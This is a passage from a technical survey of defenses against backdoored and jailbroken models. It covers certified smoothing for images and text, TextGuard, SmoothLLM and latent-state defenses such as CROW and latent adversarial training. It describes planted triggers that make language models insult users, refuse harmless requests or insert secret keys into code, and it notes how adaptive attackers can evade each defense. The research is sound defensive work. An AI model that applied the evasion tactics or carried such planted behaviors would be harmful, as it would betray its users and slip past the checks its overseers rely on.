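| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |

Spatial training did poorly against the blended picture, leaving an attack success rate of about 80%, presumably because a large picture stays recognizable when its pixels move slightly. The random changes weakened both backdoors, but the worst-case changes weakened them far more at the same clean accuracy.

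Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found the same division on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 left two patch backdoors in place and suppressed two whole-image ones. Their method uses the patches' resistance to small changes to filter the training data. It first trains an ordinary network on all the data and attacks every training image with changes of up to 2/255. It then discards the images whose predictions do not change, since a strong trigger may be keeping the prediction the same, and trains adversarially on the rest. Some poisoned images with fragile triggers get past the filter, but adversarial training handles those triggers well.

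The size of the limit matters too, though the results disagree. Gao and colleagues found that the checkerboard backdoor failed once the limit reached 16/255, at a clean accuracy of about 70%, and they criticized Weng and colleagues for overlooking larger limits. But Weng and colleagues did test 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and their attack still succeeded every time. The amount of poison may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images, while Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.5%, and Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training works better when there is less poison.

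Adversarial training may not block a backdoor even when the image changes it trains against match the trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested a trigger that is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made three types of network trained on CIFAR-10 much more accurate on adversarial examples but did not lower the attack success rate.

### Covering both kinds of trigger, and the price

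A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the type of image change that matches it, so Gao and colleagues trained against a combination of spatial changes and pixel changes of up to 2/255. They call this method Composite Adversarial Training (CAT). They compared it with several defenses, including Neural Attention Distillation, which repairs a trained model using clean images. The figures are averages over seven attacks.

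| Dataset | Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Attention Distillation | 88.2% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CAT | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 75.9% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Neural Attention Distillation | 61.8% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CAT | 56.2% | 5.5% |

CAT needs no clean data and kept the attack success rate below 6% for every attack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, one blended pattern still succeeded 22.9% of the time. CAT lowered clean accuracy by 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues' pruning reached a similar attack success rate on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, but it was tested against a different set of attacks. Adding more kinds of change to cover more triggers would probably lower accuracy further and could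 also train the network to ignore changes that alter the right answer.

Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defense and calculates subtle changes to the training images to evade it. This attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against ordinary training but less than 3% of the time against adversarial training with a limit of 8/255. This low success rate is weak evidence of safety, because Gao and colleagues suspect that the attacker's optimization problem was too hard to solve well, and a plain checkerboard patch, which requires no optimization, defeated adversarial training with a limit of 12/255.

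### Finished models and natural backdoors

Someone who downloads a backdoored model can still fine-tune it on adversarial examples. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this fine-tuning removes the backdoor, even though adversarial training on poisoned data doesn't prevent one. They searched for small image changes that made backdoored CIFAR-10 networks give any wrong answer, and the answer was usually the one the attacker had chosen. The altered images also produced internal activity similar to that of triggered images. Fine-tuning on the altered images with their correct labels therefore works much like fine-tuning on triggered images, but doesn't require knowing the trigger.

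That observation may not hold in general. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports the same kind of search on backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with several triggers, and the wrong answers were not skewed toward the attacker's category. Searching specifically for changes that produce the attacker's answer often succeeded, but those changes may exploit weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. If a search rarely reaches the planted behavior, fine-tuning on its results is less likely to remove that behavior.

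Models can also have weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call these natural backdoors. They found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made one ordinary ImageNet network assign 94% of the validation images to a single category.

They then examined five ImageNet networks, each adversarially trained with a different limit on how far an image could be moved in straight-line distance. With small limits, they could still find patches that worked more than 70% of the time. At the largest limit, 5.0, a working patch had to be larger than the size they counted as a valid trigger, but the network's accuracy on clean images was only 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary network. Even the largest limit was small for blocking patches, since a 22-by-22 patch that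 changes each of its 1,452 color values by 0.3 moves the image a distance of about 11.

Tao and colleagues also searched for triggers that alter an image's internal features, much as a photo filter changes its style. The best one they found worked 20% of the time on the network with a limit of 1.0 and 60% of the time on the network with a limit of 3.0. Each search may have missed better triggers, so the true gap could be smaller, but the network trained against larger changes was still no safer against this kind of trigger.

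## Random edits to text: deleting, masking, hashing and rewording

Gaussian noise can be added to pixel values but not directly to words, which are discrete. A defender could instead add it to the vectors that represent words inside a text model, but this gives no guarantee against the simplest kind of trigger, an inserted word. Adding "cf" to the start of "A cinematic disaster" shifts the original words by one position, so the word at every position changes and the text gains a fourth word. Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *TextGuard* that RAB, which adds Gaussian noise to training images, would have this problem if someone applied it to text.

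Many text defenses therefore use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. In this example, it is 1. Instead of adding Gaussian noise, the defender deletes words at random, masks them with a blank marker, divides them among several models or rewords the whole text.

### Deleting words

Suppose a defender deletes each word of a review with probability ψ, classifies what is left, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. An attacker then inserts n words. With probability ψⁿ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining words are then distributed exactly as if the attacker had done nothing. If the original review gets the answer "unfavorable" on a share p of its shortened copies, the altered review gets it on a share of at least

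ψⁿ · p,

and the answer stays the same as long as this is above one half. If the attacker replaces n words instead of inserting them, the bound is p − (1 − ψⁿ).

With ψ = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers six inserted words. A seventh lowers the bound to 47%. But sentences in SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences labeled positive or negative, average 19 words, and a deletion rate of 90% leaves about two of them. Two words are often too few to show whether a review is favorable, so p is unlikely to be near 0.99. Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still make sense.

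*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the deletion rate depend on the text's length, so that roughly the same number of words always remains. If about 20 words should remain, the rate is 80% for a text of 100 words and 95% for one of 400. With p = 0.99, the simple formula covers 3 inserted words at a fixed rate of 80% and 13 at a fixed rate of 95%. The formula does not apply directly when the rate depends on length, because inserting a word changes the rate, so Huang and colleagues proved a new bound that accounts for this.

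The paper tested the method on sentiment, spam and unreliable news. Compared with earlier methods, it raised the average certified radius by more than 50% and lowered clean accuracy by at most two percentage points. The paper also reports that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That is only around five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 200 tokens, each additional permitted edit multiplies the number of covered texts by millions.

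Huang and colleagues designed AdaptDel for an honestly trained model whose inputs someone alters later. But its certificates, like those for images, also hold for a backdoored model. If a clean review's certificate covers one insertion, adding the trigger "cf" doesn't change the model's answer. At a deletion rate of 90%, "cf" is missing from nine out of ten copies of the review, so the backdoor rarely activates.

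The attacker can respond by inserting "cf" 20 times. At least one then survives in 88% of the copies, and if one is enough to activate the backdoor, the attacker's answer wins the vote and may even be certified. As with images, an attacker who controls the training can also corrupt the answers on all the shortened copies of a chosen text. Another drawback is that the defender usually has to train the model on texts with missing words.

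### Masking words and filling the gaps

Masking hides some words but keeps every word in its position. The usual guarantee covers only substitutions, because an inserted word would shift the positions. A masked sentence is also unusual input for a language model, so some methods fill the gaps before querying the model.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) first have a language model reduce the text to its most important words. They then make 1,000 copies, hide a random share of the words in each, and fill the gaps with similar words, mostly from a synonym dictionary. They group the copies by meaning, keep the largest group and take the majority answer within it. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so they could test it on ChatGPT-3.5. The average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems.

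The calculation starts from the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the words the attacker changed. If the text has n words, each copy keeps s of them and the attacker has changed d, this chance is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. When there are two possible answers, the leading one is safe if p − γΔ > 0.5. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, stands for how much the filled-in copies can change the model's answers.

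The radius depends heavily on γ. For a 20-word text, with copies that keep four words and p = 0.95, the certificate covers two changed words when γ = 1 and eight when γ = 0.5. When γ = 0.4, it covers replacing all 20 words, which no sensible certificate should do. Setting γ below 1 assumes that the model reacts only mildly to the attacker's words, but a backdoor makes it react strongly to them.

The defense differs from what the proof covers in two more ways. First, the proof requires the filled-in words to depend only on the words still visible. But looking up a synonym requires knowing the hidden word, so an attacker's replacement word can apparently affect a copy even when that word is masked. Second, the radius counts changes to the shortened text, whereas the attacker edits the original and may influence which words the language model keeps.

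For many math problems, even a radius of one word is too large, since changing "five apples" to "six apples" should change the answer.

Some systems have to judge text and images together, because a caption and a picture that are each harmless can form a threat in combination. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify safety filters for such pairs by adding Gaussian noise to the image and randomly changing the words. They show that a defender can't certify the two parts separately and combine the results, because an attack can stay within both certified radii and still change the joint decision.

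The analysis also explains why text is awkward to certify on its own. The worst case depends on how much more likely each noisy copy becomes after the attack. With Gaussian noise, this ratio varies continuously, so a single threshold separates the copies that matter most from the rest. With words, the ratio takes only certain values, so many copies tie and the calculation has to divide the tied copies. Adding noise to an accompanying image breaks the ties and restores the single threshold. Like AdaptDel and CluCERT, this defends against altered inputs and does not certify that the filter itself is free of planted behavior.

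### Dividing the words among several models

TextGuard, the method of Pei and colleagues, does address planting. The defender has a possibly poisoned dataset and trains the classifier on it. Bagging and similar methods give each model a different sample of the examples. TextGuard gives each model a different part of the vocabulary:

1. Apply a hash function to every word. This is a fixed calculation that turns the word into a number and so assigns it to one of m groups. The same word always goes to the same group.
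2. Split every training text into m short texts, one for each group, and give each the label of the original.
3. Sort the words of each short text into a fixed order.
4. Train one classifier on each group.
5. Split a new text in the same way, let each classifier judge its own part and take the majority answer.

If the trigger is "cf", only one classifier receives it, in training or afterwards. The others are trained on text without it, even if the attacker has put it into a third of the dataset. Repeating the trigger doesn't help the attacker, since every copy goes to the same classifier. Sorting the words defends against attacks that rearrange a sentence, because word order no longer matters.

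A trigger made of n different words reaches at most n classifiers. In the worst case each of them moves its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The answer is therefore the same as without the trigger as long as

n ≤ (votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up)/2,

with a small correction for ties. With seven classifiers and a vote of 6 to 1, the certificate covers two trigger words. Even a unanimous vote covers only three. The comparison is with a model trained on the same labels but without the trigger words, so, as with RAB, the certificate says nothing about the harm that false labels do by themselves.

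Pei and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, for each group. The table shows certified accuracy with seven groups on HSOL, a set of short texts labeled toxic or normal. The accuracy figures cover only texts outside the attacker's category.

| Poisoned share of training data | No trigger | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, false labels | 76% | 56% | 32% | 12% |
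| 20%, false labels | 51% | 35% | 21% | 8% |
| 30%, false labels | 39% | 22% | 12% | 4% |
| Any share, correct labels | 83% | 64% | 40% | 15% |

An ordinary model trained on the data with 10% poison was 97% accurate without the trigger and 0.1% accurate with a single trigger word. So the guarantee is real, but getting it lowers accuracy by about a fifth even when no trigger appears.

TextGuard certified far more texts than methods that divide up the examples. With 1% of the data poisoned and a one-word trigger, it certified 39% of the SST-2 sentences, 62% of the HSOL texts and 76% of a set of news articles. Deep Partition Aggregation certified 12% on HSOL and none on the other two, and bagging did no better. One percent of HSOL is about 58 texts, so splitting by example would need at least 116 models to outvote the poisoned ones, and each model would have very little training data. TextGuard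 needed three models, which took about two minutes to train.

Each classifier receives only a few words in an artificial order, so a sentence such as "not a bad journey at all" is hard to judge if "not" goes to one classifier and "bad" to another. Using more groups would cover longer triggers but give each classifier even fewer words.

Pei and colleagues therefore built a second version without the guarantee. It splits up only the words that look like possible triggers, keeps the rest in their original order, and gives every classifier the complete text at prediction time. On SST-2 with 10% of the data poisoned, this version was 89–90% accurate on clean sentences, compared with 90–91% for an ordinary model. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 16% for a rare-word trigger, from 100% to 19% for an inserted sentence, and from 89% to 35% for a sentence-structure trigger.

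The results that make TextGuard look practical don't come from its theorem. On HSOL, when Pei and colleagues stopped showing the classifiers complete, ordered text, the attack success rate rose from 10% to 78% for the inserted sentence and from 44% to 87% for the sentence structure. The inserted sentence, "I watch this 3D movie", has five words, which is more than seven groups can cover. An attacker who knew about the defense and chose three trigger words that fall into three different groups raised the success rate on HSOL from 10% to 23%.

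Like bagging, TextGuard doesn't help if the backdoor is already in the pretrained weights, a case that Pei and colleagues leave to future work.

### Searching for the suspicious part of a text

Certificates for pretrained text models with a planted backdoor are rarer. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024), which is also about certifying text models against backdoors, describes the area as relatively unexplored. Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing (2025) tries to cover the case that TextGuard leaves out, in which the defender has downloaded a language model, suspects that its weights contain a backdoor, and has no access to the data used to plant it.

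The defense first searches for the parts of an input where small edits change the model's output most. This search is borrowed from "fuzzing", a software testing technique that feeds a program altered inputs to see what breaks. The defense then concentrates its random edits on the sensitive parts, since a trigger is probably among them. It also adds noise to the model's weights to try to disturb whatever the attacker planted, and it chooses the final answer by majority vote.

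The backdoor often still worked after the defense. On SST-2 with BERT, the attack success rate was 45%, 34% and 19% in three tests. With the much larger Llama-3-8B, it was 27%. Some of these successes are ordinary errors, because an undefended BERT trained on clean data misclassifies about 8% of SST-2 sentences.

The reported certified radii look much better. They average 29–37% of the tokens in a text, or six to seven words in a 19-word sentence. If these guarantees were dependable for most sentences, short triggers should hardly ever succeed, and success rates of 19–45% would be hard to explain.

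The theorem behind the radii makes the strong assumption that the smoothed model already agrees with a clean model on ordinary input. This is plausible for most texts because a backdoored model usually behaves normally without its trigger, but a defender who has no clean model can't check it for any particular text. The assumption also excludes planted dispositions that affect ordinary inputs.

Given that premise, the condition for a trigger of n tokens is

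p − (1 − ωⁿ) > 0.5.

Here p is a lower bound on the leading answer's share of the vote, and ω is a number below 1 that determines how quickly the guarantee weakens with each extra token. This bound has the same form as the one for word deletion when an attacker replaces n words.

The number of votes limits p. Suppose the defender takes 20 votes and all agree. If the true share were 86%, this would still happen 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence p can be at most 0.86. With ω = 0.95, eight tokens give 0.86 − 0.34 = 0.52, which is enough, but nine give only 0.49. Unlimited votes would raise the limit only to 13 tokens. News articles in the collection that Pei and colleagues used average 38 words, so 29–37% of one would be 11 to 14 words.

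With 20 votes and ω = 0.95, the theorem gives a radius of at most eight tokens, so it could not produce an average that large. A larger ω and more votes could. But this limit, together with the attacks that still succeed, suggests that the percentages measure how much editing the model withstood in tests. Such measurements would be useful, but they are weaker than a proof because a better attack might need fewer edits.

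### Voting on open-ended answers

Open-ended writing has no short list of answers to vote on. Two good replies to "Explain how vaccines work" will almost never be identical.

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by taking a vote on a yes-or-no question about each reply. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks append a string of apparently random characters found by computer search. These strings are fragile, and on the models Vicuna and Llama 2, replacing a random 10% of the characters in the string lowered its success rate below 1%.

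SmoothLLM makes several copies of the whole prompt and randomly inserts or replaces characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate judge decides whether each answer is objectionable. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of the objectionable answers at random; otherwise it returns one of the others at random. Robey and colleagues tested this on four kinds of jailbreak and reduced the success rates of two to near zero.

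They also derived a formula for how often the defense works. Let α be the probability that a randomly altered copy gets a harmless answer. The defense succeeds if at least half of the N copies get harmless answers, which has a probability of 95% when α = 0.7 and N = 10. To calculate α, they assumed that a jailbreak string stops working whenever at least k of its characters have changed. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images, the formula therefore holds only for attacks that are this fragile.

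Some triggers, like the one that Souly and colleagues used, may be just as fragile. But a trigger can be much shorter than a jailbreak string, and then most copies still contain it. If SmoothLLM replaces 10% of the characters, the trigger "cf" stays intact in about 81% of the copies. A single altered copy would therefore avoid the trigger 19% of the time (α = 0.19), but a vote over N = 10 copies succeeds only about 3% of the time, because the vote follows the majority. A 20-character trigger would stay intact in only about 12% of the copies, so the same vote would nearly always defeat it.

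SemanticSmooth, a related defense from 2024, changes the prompt's wording instead of its characters. It has a language model transform the prompt, for example by paraphrasing, summarizing or translating it, and again takes a vote on whether the answers are objectionable. A paraphrase will probably drop a meaningless "cf" and may break a trigger that consists of a sentence structure, but it should keep a date or a topic, because those are part of the prompt's meaning. A radius is hard to prove because there is no natural way to measure how far a paraphrase has moved from the original. If the suspect model does the paraphrasing itself, the trigger can act at that stage.

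Like SmoothLLM, SemanticSmooth was designed to stop jailbreaks, and success against jailbreaks is poor evidence that a defense works against backdoors in models that write text. The vote protects only the judge's verdict. If a trigger switches the output from English to German, as in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a judge that looks for dangerous content would approve the German text, and so would the majority. A defender could have the judge check the language instead, but would first have to guess what the attacker had planted. The same problem arises with code that has a subtle security flaw, or advice that favors one company. Even if the verdict is stable, the reply's content is not, because the user receives a single answer to a randomly altered prompt.

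One could instead vote on each token as the model writes, treating each step as a classification with tens of thousands of possible answers. But a certificate for the full reply would require a clear majority at every step. In ordinary writing, several words often fit equally well, so the leading word has only a small lead and a trigger could change the result.

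## Keeping a language model's hidden states stable

Voting over altered prompts leaves the backdoor in the model, and it works poorly for open-ended replies. A defender who has the model's weights can instead retrain the model to behave well while disturbing its hidden states. If the disturbances resemble an unknown trigger's effect on those states, the trigger should stop working.

A language model turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and its layers turn the embeddings into hidden states. A change to an embedding or a hidden state is a latent perturbation. Unlike words, these vectors can change by small amounts, so a defender can calculate which small change would do the most harm, as in adversarial training on images.

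### Why one internal change might stand for many triggers

Triggers differ in wording, length and position, but each has to change the hidden states to change the reply. If many triggers lead to the same behavior, their effects on the hidden states may be similar after a few layers. Training the model to resist that shared change could then defend against all of them.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, looked for such a pattern in several backdoored models with 32 layers each. They recorded the hidden states after the ninth layer, with and without the trigger, and plotted them in two dimensions. In each model, the trigger moved the hidden states for different prompts in roughly the same direction. The plots don't show that two different triggers in one model would have the same effect, and they can miss differences that would appear in more dimensions.

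Their comparison with a search for trigger words is better evidence. They planted a 12-token trigger at the end of prompts in one model and at the beginning in another. Then they searched for harmful 12-token strings to add at the end of prompts, and trained each model to refuse harmful requests containing those strings. The attack success rate fell from 91% to 7% in the first model but only from 90% to 79% in the second, because the search didn't cover the beginning of prompts. Searching instead for harmful changes to the hidden states, which did not require assumptions about the trigger's length or position, lowered the rates to 5% and 8%. This took 0.1 hours, compared with more than 20 for the search over words.

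### CROW: keeping neighboring layers consistent

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) observed that a trigger made a backdoored model's hidden states change abruptly between some early and middle layers, while the same words had little effect in a clean model. Their method, *CROW*, therefore penalizes abrupt changes between layers.

It measures them with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If h(l, t) is the hidden state of token t after layer l, the inconsistency of a text is

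C = average over l and t of [1 − cos(h(l, t), h(l − 1, t))].

Each training step works as follows:

1. Run a clean text through the model and calculate C.
2. Find the direction in which changing each entry of the embeddings would raise C, and shift every entry by ε = 0.1 that way. In symbols, the embeddings H become H + ε · sign(∇C).
3. Run the model on the shifted embeddings and calculate the new inconsistency, C′.
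4. Adjust the weights to lower (ordinary loss on the clean text) + α · C′.

The weight α sets how much consistency matters compared with predicting text well. Min and colleagues used 5.5 for most attacks and 11 for planted refusals.

The researchers planted three behaviors: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a line of unwanted code. For the first two, the trigger was "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", "Current year: 2024", any one of the three, or all three together. The code backdoor used only "BadMagic". CROW needed 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

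The table compares CROW with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. MT-Bench tests helpfulness, and here another language model scores it from 0 to 10. The figures for insults and refusals are averages over the five kinds of trigger.

| Model | Planted behavior | Attack success: no defense | Fine-tuning | CROW | MT-Bench: no defense | Fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
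| Llama-2-7B | Insults | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B | Insults | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B | Insults | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |
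| CodeLlama-7B | Code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.00 | 4.76 | 3.95 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Code | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 3.18 | 4.83 | 4.53 |

CROW had the lowest average attack success rate in every row. Its worst result was 25%, for refusals on Llama-2-13B with all three triggers together. In a separate test, CROW also worked on triggers that carry meaning. It lowered the attack success rates of two backdoors activated by the mention of a particular person, such as Joe Biden, from 38% to 0.6% and from 89% to 3.5%.

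### What CROW costs in helpfulness

CROW's MT-Bench scores are close to or above those of the undefended models, and Min and colleagues conclude from this that it preserves helpfulness. But the undefended models are a poor standard, because some of those with planted insults were bad at ordinary conversation, and one scored only 1.00. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples scored higher than CROW in every row of the table.

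In Llama-2-7B with planted insults triggered by "BadMagic", fine-tuning alone raised the MT-Bench score from 2.72 to 5.35 and left an attack success rate of 21.7%. With a consistency penalty but no shift in the embeddings, the score was 4.15 and the attack success rate 1.6%. The full method lowered them to 3.80 and 0.5%. So fine-tuning repaired the model's general ability, and the consistency penalty weakened the backdoor but reversed some of that repair.

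This trade-off is unsurprising because a layer works by changing the hidden states, and CROW penalizes any change in their direction, whether or not a trigger caused it. On CodeLlama-7B, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the MT-Bench score from 3.95 to 3.23.

Choosing α without knowing the trigger is as hard as choosing how much to prune. On Llama-2-7B, the "BadMagic" refusal backdoor still worked 19.6% of the time after CROW, and raising α by 1 cut that rate to below 3%.

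### Does consistency limit the Lipschitz constant?

Min and colleagues also argue theoretically that if each layer barely changes its input, its Lipschitz constant is close to 1. They conclude that the product of all the layers' constants is also close to 1, so a small change at the input stays small.

The first step doesn't follow. How far a layer moves one input is a different quantity from how far it pushes two inputs apart. Take

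f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x).

This function never moves a number by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which reaches 11. It maps 0 to 0 and 0.001 to about 0.0094, so the gap between them grows more than ninefold. CROW shifts the embeddings to find inputs that the layer moves a long way. This function has no such inputs, so the shift wouldn't reveal the steep slope.

Small movements do imply a weaker limit on how far apart the layers can push two vectors. If a layer moves every vector by at most τ, it can add at most 2τ to the distance between two vectors, and N such layers can add at most 2Nτ. For 32 layers, with τ equal to a tenth of the vectors' length, that is 6.4 times their length. This limit rules nothing out, because two vectors of equal length can never be more than twice that length apart.

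Cosine similarity also ignores length. A layer that doubles every vector is perfectly consistent by this measure, but its Lipschitz constant is 2. Min and colleagues assume that normalization inside the model keeps lengths nearly constant. Even if this holds, training checks consistency only on 100 clean texts and slightly shifted versions of them, and a trigger may produce hidden states very different from the ones checked.

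The evidence for CROW therefore comes from its experiments, which don't include an attacker who prepares for the defense. Such an attacker could add the same consistency penalty while planting the backdoor, so that the trigger works without abrupt changes between layers. Min and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might do something like this.

### CROW on newer models

Kim and colleagues tested CROW again in 2026 on two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They used the trigger "BadMagic" and a phrase giving the current year, and planted insults, refusals, or a secret key inserted into code. Before any defense, every backdoor worked at least 97.5% of the time. These are the attack success rates after CROW:

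| Planted behavior | Trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | "BadMagic" | 1.5% | 10.5% |
| Insults | Year | 0% | 0.5% |
| Refusals | "BadMagic" | 24.5% | 92.5% |
| Refusals | Year | 1.5% | 93.5% |
| Secret key in code | "BadMagic" | 2.5% | 95.5% |
| Secret key in code | Year | 0% | 87.0% |

On Qwen, CROW's average of 63% was barely better than the 65% for ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which needs to know the trigger, and they set α to 5.5 for refusals where Min and colleagues had used 11. The lower α may explain the refusal results on Qwen, but it is less likely to explain the code results, since Min and colleagues also used 5.5 for code. The code backdoor was also harder in one respect, because Kim and colleagues trained it to appear only when a prompt contained the trigger and asked for code.

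On Gemma, CROW removed most of the backdoors but damaged the model. Averaged over the six attacks, accuracy on school-level math problems fell from 68% to 46%, and the score on an instruction-following test fell from 71% to 43%. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by only about two points, so a defender who checked only factual knowledge would have missed most of the harm.

CROW also raised Gemma's rate of harmful replies to harmful requests by 20 percentage points in a safety test, possibly because backdoors and refusals partly share the same internal mechanisms. Kim and colleagues estimated the direction in which each trigger moved the hidden states and found that it overlapped with directions that control refusal. When they removed the direction for one insult backdoor from Gemma without protecting refusals, the rate of harmful replies rose by 14 percentage points. They did not show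 that CROW increases harmful replies in the same way, but the overlap is a problem for any defense that makes a model ignore a whole class of internal changes.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CROW was generally less effective than CleanGen against backdoors that plant a bias in Llama-2-7B. CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model and replaces suspicious tokens. CROW also tended to reduce the model's general ability more. Min and colleagues had found CROW better than CleanGen at stopping planted refusals in most of their tests, so which defense works better seems to depend on the planted behavior.

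### Training against the worst internal change

CROW looks for shifts that make the layers inconsistent, whatever the model then writes. Latent adversarial training looks for internal changes that make the output wrong. Split the model into a first part f, which turns an input x into hidden states, and a second part g, which turns those into an output. For desired outputs yᵢ and a loss ℓ, the method aims for

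min over the weights of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

This is the same objective as in adversarial training on images, except that the change δᵢ is applied to the hidden states instead of the input. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used this untargeted version, which needs examples of good behavior but no examples of the planted behavior.

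The first test of latent training used an image network with eight backdoors. Four were triggered by a patch, and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some images. For the patches, latent training improved the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on triggered images 68% more than input-level adversarial training did. For the natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%, and for a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, it was 1.0%.

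The results for Llama-2-7B were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight keywords, each followed by a nonsense reply, using 25 poisoned examples for each. They then trained the model on 10,000 good examples while disturbing the hidden states after the fourth layer. They tested the same eight backdoors with two datasets of ordinary conversation. This latent training did better than adversarial training on the embeddings with one dataset and worse with the other. With some settings, both methods made the planted replies more likely than before, and so did random disturbances. Casper and colleagues measured the probability of the planted replies rather than an attack success rate.

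Whether this training reaches a trigger depends on ε. The perturbation class includes hidden states that no text can produce, which helps if the search can then reach a planted behavior without the trigger's words. But a triggered prompt's hidden states may still lie outside that class. In one of Kim and colleagues' models, the trigger moved the hidden states of a late layer by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor's direction. Casper and colleagues say that ε has no clear meaning in hidden states and is hard to choose in a principled way. The choice of layer also mattered, and they picked layers by comparing results across several.

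### Aiming at a known behavior

A defender who can describe the unwanted behavior can search for changes to the hidden states that produce it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this targeted latent adversarial training. For each prompt xᵢ, the defender supplies a good reply yᵢ and a bad reply ỹᵢ. The search makes the bad reply as likely as possible by choosing the δᵢ that minimizes ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ). Training then adjusts the weights so that, even with δᵢ added, the model gives the good reply a higher probability than the bad one.

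They tested it on five existing models that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. They started with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model to prefer one reply over another, and added perturbations at four layers. A separate reward model scored how safe the replies were. The table gives the average scores for four of the models on triggered prompts, with higher scores meaning safer replies.

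| Trigger | No defense | DPO | DPO with latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger, but adding latent training removed most of the backdoor's effect. Latent training lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone, and scores on prompts without a trigger stayed above those of the undefended models.

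Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem posed by the Sleeper Agents experiment, in which backdoors survived safety training, but all five models they tested had the same planted behavior, complying with harmful requests. The defenders knew what kind of behavior to look for and trained against harmful replies. They took those replies from a separate dataset instead of from the backdoored models, so they did not need the attacker's exact wording.

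It is also unclear whether the training removes a behavior or only suppresses it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to forget knowledge about biology and hacking, then retrained it on two examples of the forgotten material, up to 20 times. On average, this restored 75% of the lost performance when they had used standard methods to make the model forget, and 60% when they had added latent training. Latent training therefore made the knowledge harder to recover but did not remove it. The researchers did not run this test on the backdoored models.

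### One shared change for every prompt

Zeng and colleagues' defense, BEEAR, also steers the model toward a known behavior, but it looks for a single change δ that works on all prompts. This fits the way a trigger works, since the attacker wants the same few words to be effective on many requests. Let ℓ(x, δ, y) be the loss for reply y when the defender adds δ to the hidden states of prompt x. The method alternates between two steps:

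1. Find the δ that minimizes the average of ℓ(x, δ, bad reply) − ℓ(x, δ, good reply) over a set of prompts.
2. Adjust the weights to minimize the average of ℓ(x, δ, good reply), plus the ordinary loss on a set of normal conversations.

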